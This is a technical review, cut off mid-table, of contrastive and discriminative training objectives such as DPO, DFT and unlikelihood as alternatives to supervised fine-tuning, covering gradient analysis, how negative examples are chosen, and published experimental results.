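# Contrastive and discriminative training objectives as alternatives to supervised fine-tuning of language models

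## What supervised fine-tuning optimises and what it leaves undone

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step in turning a pretrained language model, which can continue text of any kind, into one that answers questions and follows instructions. The training data are demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt with one good answer. Training raises the probability of every token in that answer.

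Contrastive objectives also use other candidate answers to the same prompt, called negatives, and the loss depends on how the good answer's score compares with theirs. A negative need not be wrong, but training lowers its score relative to the good answer's. Most contrastive objectives are also discriminative, meaning they train the model to pick the good answer from a set of candidates. The SFT loss function does somewhat discourage what a model should not write, although the usual argument for contrastive objectives is that SFT only teaches it what to write.

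### From token probabilities to the SFT loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of "learning", which may be one token or may split into "learn" and "-ing". Take a prompt $x$ and an answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$. At position $t$ the network takes in the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens, written $y_{<t}$, and computes one number for each token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, $z_k$ for token $k$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

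$$\pi(k \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

This is the model's next-token distribution. Multiplying along the answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Long answers have tiny probabilities even under a confident model. If each of 200 tokens has probability 0.98, the answer as a whole has probability 0.018, and the other 98% belongs to other answers, many of them small rewordings. Logarithms turn the product into a sum and are easier to handle. The SFT loss for one demonstration is the negative of that sum,

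$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and training minimises its average over all demonstrations. The context in each term matters for what follows. The model predicts token $t$ after the demonstration's own earlier tokens, never after tokens that it has produced itself.

Many contrastive methods compare whole answers by log-probability, which makes most sense if probable answers tend to be good ones. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) tested this on six benchmarks with answers from the pretrained model Qwen3-8B-Base. Log-probability correlated almost perfectly with correctness on MATH500 mathematics problems, and more weakly on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU. The correlation was negative on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions. These correlations use averages over ten bins of answers, which smooths out noise, so the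 link for single answers is weaker than the figures suggest.

### The preference stage and the DPO loss

A second stage, preference optimisation (PO), usually follows SFT, and the two-stage pipeline is written SFT→PO. PO trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or a reward model (a network trained to predict human judgments) has marked one answer as better. Zeng and colleagues describe SFT as teaching the model to imitate an expert and PO as teaching it to tell better behaviour from worse.

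Early versions of the second stage fitted a reward model to the pairs and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers earn more reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both steps. Their method, DPO, keeps the goal of the older pipeline, which is to earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference is a frozen copy of the model, normally as SFT left it. The ideal model for that goal has a known form:

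$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference holds the model back. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues then assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The prompt-only term cancels in the difference. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\hat r(y)$ for the scaled log-ratio of model to reference, it reads:

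$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

At the first step the model equals its reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The gradient pushes $\log \pi(y_w \mid x)$ up and $\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$ down, with a weight that starts at one half and shrinks as the model separates the pair. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weight the model can degenerate. The preferred answer can still become less probable during training, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios and decreases if the rejected answer's log-probability falls further.

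DPO is therefore a widely used contrastive objective, but it needs a person or an automated system to label the pairs. The proposed alternatives to SFT are meant to introduce contrast earlier in training, often without preference labels.

Pipelines in 2026 often have more stages than SFT→PO. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) describes a common recipe of SFT on curated demonstrations, reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, and on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model guides the student on answers the student has sampled. SFT remains the foundation and contributes much of the improvement. SFT alone raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks from 34.0 to 47.3 in *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

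Preference training after SFT can have little effect on the stances a model takes on contested topics. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked these stances through both stages. SFT on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised a small Llama 3 model's average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, and the shift was essentially complete after 9% of the training steps. In their comparison of preference methods, DPO on the UltraFeedback preference dataset changed the average probability of any stance on abortion, immigration or climate change by at most 0.13. They attributed this to the preferred and rejected answers expressing almost the same values, which left DPO little difference to learn.

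### Generative and discriminative training

In *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) ask why language models should need a preference stage when image classifiers do not. Engineers train a classifier on photographs labelled, for example, "dog" or "cat", without adding a second round of data stating that "dog" is preferable to "cat" for a given photograph.

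Guo and colleagues answer that the classifier's training is discriminative and SFT is generative. A discriminative classifier scores each class and learns to score the true class highest. A generative approach models how the data arise. To classify photographs, it would learn what dogs and cats each look like, then choose the description that better fits a new picture. Such a model can learn a great deal about fur and grass without learning much about the few features that separate dogs from cats. SFT is generative in the sense that it models how an answer is produced, token by token.

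The discriminative counterpart for whole answers gives each answer a score $s(y,x)$ and defines

$$P_d(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(s(y,x)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(s(y',x)/\tau\big)},$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the highest scores dominate. Discriminative fine-tuning (DFT), the method that Guo and colleagues propose, maximises this probability with the help of sampled answers.

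SFT and discriminative training overlap more than the example of dogs and cats suggests. At each position, SFT trains a classifier. The prompt and the earlier tokens are the input, the vocabulary is the list of classes, and the loss is the same softmax cross-entropy that trains image classifiers. The two approaches can also coincide for whole answers. If the score is $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ and $\tau = 1$, the denominator is the total probability of all possible answers, which is one, so $P_d(y \mid x)$ equals $\pi(y \mid x)$ and the discriminative loss equals the SFT loss. They differ only if something else changes, such as the temperature, the score (for instance, log-probability per token instead of the total) or the set of candidates in the sum.

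### The charge that SFT is one-sided

Guo and colleagues argue that SFT has "one-sided optimization power" because it raises the likelihood of the good answer's tokens without guaranteeing that the bad answer's tokens become unlikely. Their example is the question of which number is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. The good answer ends in "9.9" and the bad one in "9.11", so the two differ only in the last token, "9" or "11".

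Some invented numbers make the charge testable. Suppose that at this position the model gives probability 0.3 to "9", 0.6 to "11" and 0.1 to the rest of the vocabulary, treated here as one token. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, write the derivative of a cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of token $k$ as

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - Q_k,$$

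where $p_k$ is the model's probability for the token and $Q_k$ is the target. Under SFT the target is one for the demonstrated token and zero for every other. The derivatives are therefore −0.7, +0.6 and +0.1. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, which reverses the signs, and the table shows the result of a single step taken directly on the logits.

| Last token | Probability before | Push on the logit | After a step of size 0.1 | After a step of size 1 |
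|---|---|---|---|---|
| "9" (right) | 0.300 | +0.7 | 0.326 | 0.590 |
| "11" (wrong) | 0.600 | −0.6 | 0.573 | 0.322 |
| All others | 0.100 | −0.1 | 0.100 | 0.088 |

SFT raises the correct token's logit and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. The most likely wrong token receives most of this downward push, so it is pushed down nearly as hard as the correct token is pushed up.

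Cross-entropy implicitly suppresses every token other than the demonstrated one, because the probabilities must sum to one (*Diversity or Precision?*, 2025). *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024), whose method adds a preference term to SFT, argues instead that cross-entropy gives "no direct penalty or compensation for the logits of non-answer tokens", because the loss multiplies the terms for those tokens by zero. Those terms are zero, but the remaining term is the log-probability of the demonstrated token, and that probability has every logit in its denominator.

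Fu and colleagues go slightly too far in the other direction when they write that SFT lowers the probability of every other token. SFT does lower all the other logits, but the probability of a rare token can still rise slightly while that of the leading rival falls. In the small step above, the probability of the "others" rises from 0.1000 to 0.1004.

The criticism is therefore wrong in its simple form. On a training prompt, the gradient reaches zero only when the correct token has probability one, and once that token's probability exceeds one half, no other token can be more probable. Guo and colleagues are correct that "11" might still be likely when training ends. If it is, training stopped too soon or the model could not fit the example, because the loss pushes the probability of "11" down throughout training.

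### What survives of the charge

The 9.11 example makes SFT look better than it is, because the two answers agree up to the last token, so the error falls where the demonstration trains the model. Suppose instead that the wrong answer had begun "Since 11 is more than 9". SFT would lower the probability of opening with "Since" rather than "The", but that is only a difference in wording. The mistake comes a few tokens later, after a prefix that the demonstration does not contain, so the loss for that demonstration has no term for the probabilities there.

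SFT trains only on correct prefixes. It raises the probability of the tokens that a wrong answer shares with the demonstration before the two diverge, lowers the probability of the wrong answer's first differing token, and has no direct effect on the probabilities of the tokens after that. If the model makes a mistake while generating its own answer, it has not been trained to continue from there.

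SFT also penalises correct and incorrect departures from the demonstration alike. If the model had put its 0.6 on "90" instead of "11", the answer would have ended in "9.90", which is correct, but the push on the logit for "90" would still have been −0.6. The gradient depends on how probable an alternative is, not on whether it is wrong. Xie and colleagues point out that using a one-hot target amounts to assuming that each observed token is the only correct one, when most prompts allow several phrasings and lines of reasoning. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* adds that the largest corrections go to demonstrated tokens to which the model assigns low probability, which are also the tokens whose reliability is most in doubt.

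Fu and colleagues compared token probabilities before and after training and found that supervised fine-tuning shifted them across the entire response, while reinforcement learning changed them for only a small subset of tokens.

Fixing this second weakness does not necessarily require negative examples. Xie and colleagues replace the one-hot target with a mixture of the demonstrated token and a distribution over plausible alternatives, which a teacher model helps to supply. They report consistent improvements across ten combinations of reasoning dataset and model. Since a softer target can also improve on plain SFT, such an improvement is only weak evidence for the value of contrast itself.

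The last surviving point concerns answers that never appear in training. The table above moved logits directly, whereas real training moves parameters that all prompts and answers share. Raising one answer therefore changes the probability of others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, work out by how much. After one small step on a training example $u$, the change in the log-probabilities for some other example $o$ is approximately

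$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid o) \approx -\eta\, A(o)\, K(o,u)\, G(u).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $G(u)$ is the residual, prediction minus one-hot target. The term $K(o,u)$ measures how similar the two examples are by how much the network's gradients on them overlap, and $A(o)$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Images of 4 and 9 look alike, so $K$ is large between them, and training on a 4 with the label "4" also makes that label more probable for images of 9. Similarly, training a language model on a demonstration has two opposing effects on a wrong answer that resembles it. The resemblance raises the wrong answer's probability through $K$, while the requirement that all probabilities sum to one lowers it. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is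 larger.

### Measurements of wrong answers during SFT

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogue pairs with human preference labels. They left the rejected answers out of the loss and only recorded their log-probabilities. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers rose together, and some rejected answers ended up more probable than the preferred ones.

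Ren and Sutherland repeated the observation with more controls. They drew 5,000 training examples from HH-RLHF and from UltraFeedback, and fine-tuned Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models. Every 25 updates they measured the average log-probability of several kinds of answer to 500 of the training prompts:

| Answer to the training prompt | Log-probability during SFT |
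|---|---|
| The demonstration itself | Rises throughout |
| The rejected answer to the same prompt | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Rephrasings of the demonstration by ChatGPT | Rise slightly, then fall |
| An unrelated but grammatical English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The demonstration's words in random order | Falls throughout |
| A demonstration for another training prompt | Rises throughout, more slowly |

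The unrelated sentence, which serves as a control, at first becomes more likely just as the rejected answer does, so a good part of the early rise must reflect the model's adjustment to ordinary English prose of the kind it is trained on. A rising curve for rejected answers, as in the ORPO experiment, therefore does not show that SFT teaches the faults in those answers. The ORPO run may also have covered only the early phase, when all fluent text becomes more likely, though neither paper tests that explanation.

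More worryingly, the final row of the table shows that answers to other questions keep gaining probability throughout training, because the model trains on them directly under their own prompts. Ren and Sutherland suggest this as a cause of one kind of hallucination, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with facts or phrases from the answer to another.

These measurements use training prompts, but Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested questions the model had not trained on. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B for one pass over 6,615 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC benchmark, each paired with only its correct answer. Accuracy on 1,172 held-out questions rose from 60% to 66%. The correct answers to those questions became more probable, and text from unrelated subjects became less probable. The most plausible wrong answer hardly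 changed in probability, whereas SFT had made near misses more probable in the dialogue experiments.

Ultimately, the model should rank the preferred answer above the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on preferred answers and found no significant rise in ranking accuracy. They do not find this surprising, because such data contains no information about how the two answers compare. Answer length confounds the measure, because preferred answers are often longer and every extra token lowers the total probability. Preference tuning did not fix the problem either, as most of the preference-tuned models they examined ranked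 fewer than 60% of pairs correctly.

### Where a gain from contrast could come from

None of these results means that SFT aims at the wrong target. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the distribution from which the demonstrations come. The expected SFT loss for a prompt splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$$

The expected SFT loss is the entropy $H(p)$ of the demonstration distribution $p$ plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$ to the model's distribution $\pi$. The entropy does not depend on the model, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $p$. SFT therefore recovers $p$ exactly if it has unlimited demonstrations, a network able to represent $p$ and an optimiser that finds the minimum. Under these conditions, the model gives zero probability to any answer the demonstrators never give, without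 needing it as a negative example.

Contrastive training can therefore help only if data is limited, the model lacks capacity, or the negatives carry extra information. Limited data is the most obvious of these. A typical dataset has one answer per prompt, so the model has to generalise to new prompts, and it can assign probability to near misses as well as good answers. Training on negatives can teach it to distinguish the two.

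Limited capacity matters because the divergence above is asymmetric. It penalises a model heavily for giving almost no probability to an answer that the demonstrators give, but only mildly for giving some probability to answers that they do not. A model that cannot match $p$ will therefore tend to spread probability over answers that the demonstrators do not give. A contrastive loss may use the same capacity better by concentrating on the order of the candidates.

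Feedback on answers can provide information that no number of demonstrations can replace. Demonstrators make mistakes, and a model that imitated them perfectly would make mistakes at the same rate. Training can correct for this if a person or an automatic checker identifies particular answers as wrong. When training instead samples an answer from the model and merely assumes it is worse than the demonstration, no person or checker has judged that answer. The sample shows only where the model currently places probability, so it can help only by making better use of limited data or limited capacity.

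## Choosing the wrong answers to train against

Most demonstration datasets contain no negatives, so training with a contrastive objective requires finding or making them. The usual sources differ widely in how many resources they take and in how much a model can learn from them.

| Source of negatives | Cost | Risk that the answer is right | How hard it is to tell from the good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
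| The model's own samples | One generation each, repeated as the model changes | High wherever the model already does well | Hard in content, often easy in style if a person wrote the good answer |
| Samples under a prompt asking for bad answers | One generation each | Lower, though some will still be good | Often easy |
| Edited or corrupted good answers | Almost nothing for automatic edits, more for a carefully planted error | Low if the edit changes a fact or a number | Trivial for shuffled words, very hard for one changed digit |
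| Failed attempts marked by a checker | Several generations per prompt, plus a checker and reference answers | Depends on the checker and on the model's success rate | Varies from gibberish to near misses |
| A weaker model's answers | Cheap generation | High on easy prompts | Usually easy |

### What each source supplies

*From Oracle to Noisy Context* (2026) uses a speech-recognition model's own output as negatives. After SFT, a DPO stage trains on the utterances the model still gets wrong, with the correct transcript as the preferred answer and the model's transcript as the rejected one. This suits transcription because a transcript that differs from the correct one nearly always contains a mistake, whereas an essay can differ from the demonstration in every sentence and be just as good.

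Discriminative fine-tuning (DFT) can sample its negatives from a model instructed in the system prompt to answer unhelpfully, which makes good answers less likely. This instruction may also change the tone of the answers. If the bad answers are all curt, the model being trained can tell them apart from the good ones within a few words, without learning anything about content.

Editing a demonstration offers the most control over the negative. Changing one number in a worked solution gives a negative that matches the demonstration up to the error. But the later steps then contradict the changed one unless the editor rewrites them too. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, rule out simply breaking a solution's logic because reward models easily detect such errors.

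A weaker model makes plenty of mistakes, but not necessarily the ones the stronger model tends to make, and its answers may be recognizable by their style. Some experiments take both answers in a pair from weak models and treat the answer from the stronger of the two as the preferred one.

### Wrong answers that are right

A checker that compares final answers can mark correct attempts as failed. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such checkers and found that rule-based ones mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers. Unit tests for computer programs tend instead to pass faulty code, which puts bad answers on the preferred side of a pair.

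The share of negatives that are actually correct can be much higher than the checker's error rate. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled four answers to each of about 250,000 mathematics problems from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. A widely used checker rejected 226,000 well-formed answers. Two other language models independently judged 87,000 of these (38.5%) to be correct, and the authors agreed with 199 of the 200 judgments they reviewed by hand. The checker's mistakes mostly involved answers that contained ordinary words, were formatted differently, or used equivalent notation.

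The model's success rate explains part of this, because the same checker supplies worse negatives as the model improves. For example, a checker might reject 10% of right answers and never accept a wrong one. If the model solves 30% of the problems, 1,000 attempts yield 700 wrong answers and 30 rejected right ones, so 4% of the negatives are right. If it solves 80%, they yield 200 wrong answers and 80 rejected right ones, so 29% of the negatives are right.

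### Near misses and random errors

Hamdan and Yuret tested whether the plausibility of a negative matters. They had already trained a Mistral-7B model on right answers to the ARC questions, and they trained a second copy on wrong answers, also with the SFT loss. For each test question, they computed every option's log-likelihood under both copies and chose the option with the largest difference, which raised accuracy from 66% to 81%. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a passage, accuracy rose from 85% to 96%.

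Most of the gain came early. Increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128, which took only eight more updates, added nearly 15 points, whereas doubling the number of right answers added less than one point. A model cannot learn much science from so few wrong answers, and Hamdan and Yuret conclude that it already had the knowledge from pretraining.

They then varied the wrong answers. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", where the right answer is table salt, the near miss was "salt water", another option for the same question. The irrelevant answer, "reduce the energy requirements", came from a different science question, and the unrelated one, "is playing the piano", came from HellaSwag. Near misses worked best, but even the unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%. This may be because a copy trained on unrelated answers learns to ignore the question, so subtracting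 its log-likelihood removes the advantage an option gets merely from common wording.

The near misses had another advantage in this test because they came from the same kind of exam as the wrong options in the test questions. The second copy could therefore learn what examiners' wrong options look like as well as which facts are false. Training also used no contrastive loss. The comparison happens only when the two copies score an answer, and the pair cannot easily generate text. The experiment is good evidence that near misses help a model recognise errors, but it does not show whether training against them helps a model write better answers.

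### Wrong but convincing reasoning

To test generated answers, Di and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to produce convincing wrong solutions, using reinforcement learning with a partly reversed reward. A well-formed solution with a wrong final answer earned 1 point, plus bonuses from a reward model and a language-model judge for the apparent quality of its reasoning. A solution with the right final answer earned only the judge's bonus, and a malformed one lost a point. Without that penalty, a solution could have counted as wrong simply because it left out the final answer.

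The reward model scored these negatives almost as highly as correct solutions, while it gave ordinary failed attempts mostly negative scores. The errors in ordinary failures were mainly faulty logic, whereas these negatives more often applied a wrong theorem or fact within a coherent argument.

Di and colleagues then further trained three models that had already undergone reinforcement learning on mathematics. In the DPO runs, the preferred answers were always the model's own correct solutions, and only the source of the negatives changed. The table gives means over seven benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores because the paper's printed averages divide the sum of seven scores by eight.

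| Training after reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| DPO against ordinary failed attempts | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO against negatives from a generator trained with a language-model judge | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| DPO against the plausible negatives | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |
| SFT on wrong reasoning | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |

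The plausible negatives added between 0.3 and 0.6 points, much less than the 2.03% in the paper's abstract. On Qwen2.5-7B, the whole gain came from ARC, and the mean of the other six benchmarks fell slightly. Differences this small could easily be noise. The losses from ordinary failed attempts are more striking, especially the 4.4 points on the 3B model. They suggest that carelessly chosen negatives can lower scores by more than carefully chosen ones raise them.

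An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this time without the earlier reinforcement learning, tested the effects of plausibility and correctness separately. DPO with the full method raised the mean score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.3 to 34.5. The mean was 32.3 when Di and colleagues removed the reward model's bonus for convincing reasoning, and 27.0, well below the model's starting point, when they removed the requirement that the final answer be wrong. Allowing correct answers among the negatives lowered the mean more than three times as much as making the negatives less convincing.

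### Evidence that hard negatives matter little, or hurt

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt, then varied either the preferred or the rejected answer while keeping the other fixed. They measured the results with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with those of a baseline, with a correction for length. When they trained on UltraFeedback prompts, preferring the best answer and rejecting the worst gave a win rate of 36.5%. Rejecting the second-best answer instead lowered the win rate to 33.6%, while preferring the second-worst answer over the worst lowered it to 25.8%. The quality of the preferred answer mattered far more than that of the rejected one, and easier negatives did slightly better than harder ones.

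Pan and colleagues also show why unfiltered samples from the current model may add little. When $\beta$ is small, DPO weights every pair by roughly one half. If the weight were exactly constant, the average push on the negatives would vanish:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The model produces its most likely answers most often, so training pushes them down most often, and the effects cancel on average. This leaves the SFT gradient on the good answers and a smaller term that keeps the model near its reference. In the experiment, DPO with fresh samples as negatives reached 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for continued SFT on the same good answers. With prompts from another dataset, Open Assistant 2, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%.

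The cancellation depends on using every sample. If a checker passes on only the wrong ones, the average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ wrong}\big] = \nabla \log P_\pi(\text{wrong} \mid x),$$

and pushing against it lowers the total probability of a wrong answer. A filter for correctness therefore does more than remove noise, since it supplies the information that makes these negatives useful.

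Two more papers report that difficult pairs harm training. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, drew 5,000 pairs from each of three groups in UltraFeedback, sorted by the gap between the two answers' ratings, and trained Llama-3-8B on each set with DPO. Results worsened as the gap shrank. Plain SFT on the preferred answers from the small-gap pairs still helped, so those answers were sound. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) instead measures difficulty by validation loss, and improves DPO by filtering out the hardest pairs, which it describes as beyond the model's capacity.

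These findings conflict less with the near-miss results than they seem to, because "hard" has two meanings. The wrong options in ARC are definitely wrong, however tempting. When two answers have similar ratings, the rater saw little difference between them, and the rejected one may well be as good as the other. These doubtful pairs do more harm in DPO because its weighting emphasises pairs that the model has not yet separated, as *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) points out. The best negatives are probably tempting answers that are reliably known to be wrong.

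### Using wrong answers without contrast

Wrong answers can also serve as ordinary SFT targets, which raises their probability. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) report large gains from this approach in *Learning from Mistakes*. They collected solutions to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, sorted them by whether the final answer matched the reference, and trained five models on equal numbers of matching or non-matching solutions.

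For Qwen2.5-7B, the average mathematics score was 53.5 with either set. On general reasoning benchmarks, which the training data did not cover, the model scored 44.5 before training, 51.4 after training on the matching solutions and 66.2 after training on the non-matching ones. The advantage of the non-matching solutions averaged 12 points across the five models. It was much smaller when the training questions came from MMLU, a multi-subject knowledge test. Models trained on those questions gained an average of 2 points on mathematics, and the two largest models gained nothing.

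One failed solution shows how this might work. The problem asks for a car's average speed, given a graph of the distance it has travelled. The solution takes each unit on the vertical scale as 40 miles instead of 20, but the remaining steps are sound. It divides the distance at the last point by five hours and gets 64 miles per hour instead of 32. SFT on this text therefore trains the model on one misreading and many correct steps. Tian and colleagues also found that models fitted the failed solutions more slowly and then explored more alternatives while reasoning, which they attribute to the variety of the errors.

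A more serious doubt is whether the solutions were wrong. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors, and it attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 failed mathematics solutions (71%) to incorrect reference answers or to software that misread correct answers. For MMLU the share was 23%. The large benefit therefore appeared in the dataset where most of the "wrong" solutions may have been right. The failures may also come from harder problems, which would be another reason they were useful. The experiment is a good argument against discarding every rejected solution, but weak evidence that mistakes themselves are worth imitating. In Di and colleagues' runs, SFT on wrong reasoning gave all three models lower average scores than reinforcement learning alone, although some scores outside mathematics rose.

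Labelling bad text as bad does not necessarily stop a model from learning to produce it. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on data that included insecure code, either presented as correct or wrapped in warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The model wrote insecure code in 16.7% of test outputs before fine-tuning, 83.3% after training on the code presented as correct, and 76.7% after training on the code with warnings. Every output from the model trained with warnings repeated the warning format.

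Enkhbayar does not give the number of outputs, but all the reported rates for insecure code fit a sample of 30 per condition. With that sample size, the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% would be uncertain by about 20 points either way, so the warnings may have helped somewhat. The rise from 16.7%, however, is too large to be chance. SFT should produce such a rise, since the warning and the insecure code were both part of the target text.

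The outcome should depend on which tokens the loss covers. In *Learning What to Learn*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a stronger teacher model to find the first error in a nearly correct attempt, explain it, and supply the correct next step and a new solution. They put the failed attempt in the prompt and train the student to produce the explanation, the correct step and the new solution. Because the loss doesn't cover the failed attempt, this avoids the problem with warnings without needing a contrastive loss.

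### A procedure for preparing negatives

The evidence supports spending more effort on removing right answers from the set of wrong ones than on making the wrong ones harder to tell from right ones. The following procedure is reasonable for a dataset of demonstrations.

1. Sample four to eight answers per prompt from the model that will undergo training. Discard answers that broke off at the length limit or lack a final answer, since the model can learn to reject these from their form alone.

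2. Remove duplicates, including answers that differ only in spacing or punctuation. Otherwise one common mistake can dominate the negatives for a prompt.

3. Remove right answers. Where a checker exists, pass everything it rejects to a second judge, preferably two different language models, and drop any answer that either of them considers correct. This discards some usable negatives, which is cheap compared with training against right answers. Then read 100 of the remaining negatives by hand. If none is right, the true share is probably below 3%. For open-ended prompts, where no answer is simply wrong, require a clear gap in ratings instead.

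4. Compare lengths. Choose the longer answer in every pair and count how often it is the good one. If the result is far from 50%, the model can reduce its loss by changing the length of its answers, so resample or match the pairs by length. The same test works for other surface features, such as bullet points or opening phrases.

5. Inspect the score gaps before training. Subtract the negative's log-probability per token from the good answer's and plot the differences. DPO's own score is no use yet, since it starts at zero for every answer. Where the good answer is already far ahead, the pair has little left to teach. Where the negative is far ahead, read the pair, because the negative may be right or the demonstration faulty. Pairs that remain doubtful can go to plain SFT on the good answer.

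6. Repeat the sampling and the checks if training continues for long. The model's mistakes will have changed, and more of its rejected answers will be right.

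## Choosing the loss and the score

Once every prompt has a good answer and some negatives, the remaining choices are the score and the loss. The score is the number used to compare whole answers. The loss determines how strongly training raises or lowers each answer's score, given the current scores. Most of the options are older than chatbots, and some of the cleanest comparisons between them come from machine translation and summarisation.

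### Discriminative training before chatbots

Speech recognisers of the 1980s used hidden Markov models, which describe how a string of words gives rise to sound. Maximum-likelihood training made each recording $x$ probable given its transcript $y$, whether or not some other transcript explained the recording better. In 1986 a group at IBM proposed maximum mutual information training, which instead maximises

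$$\log \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}.$$

Wrong transcripts appear in the denominator, so the correct transcript can only gain at their expense.

By Bayes' rule, the fraction equals $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the transcript given the sound. A language model directly computes the probability of an answer given a prompt, and SFT maximises that probability. SFT therefore corresponds to the discriminative method in speech rather than the generative one, so the earlier gains from mutual information training are not evidence that SFT lacks something. Later speech networks also computed $p(y \mid x)$ directly, but *Task Loss Estimation for Sequence Prediction* (2015) still achieved a lower character error rate than cross-entropy training by using a loss that sets a target score for every possible output.

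Translation researchers instead wanted to improve BLEU, the score they used to judge systems, which token-level training does not directly optimise. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation. From 2003 on, they tuned their systems to pick high-BLEU translations from lists of candidates. In *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017) adapted five losses for this kind of training to neural networks. They trained on 160,000 German–English sentence pairs with 16 candidates per sentence, and repeated every run with five random seeds.

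Token-level training scored 31.78 BLEU, or 32.23 with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability onto other tokens. The five sequence-level losses, each combined with the token-level loss, scored between 32.55 and 32.84, so they differed by at most 0.3 points. Generating new candidates throughout training, instead of once beforehand, added 0.4 points but made training 26 times slower. On a much larger English–French dataset, the best of the losses added 0.37 points to one baseline and 0.20 to a stronger one.

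### A menu of losses

In the table below, $s_+$ is the good answer's score, $s_j$ is the score of negative $j$, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The weight is how strongly the loss pushes down a negative's score or, for unlikelihood, a token's logit. Multiplying some of the losses by $\tau$ puts their weights on the same scale.

| Loss | Formula for one prompt | Weight on a negative | What it needs |
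|---|---|---|---|
| Token unlikelihood | $-\log p(y_t) - \alpha \sum_c \log(1-p(c))$ at each position | $\alpha\,p(c)$, in addition to SFT's own push | Tokens known to be bad |
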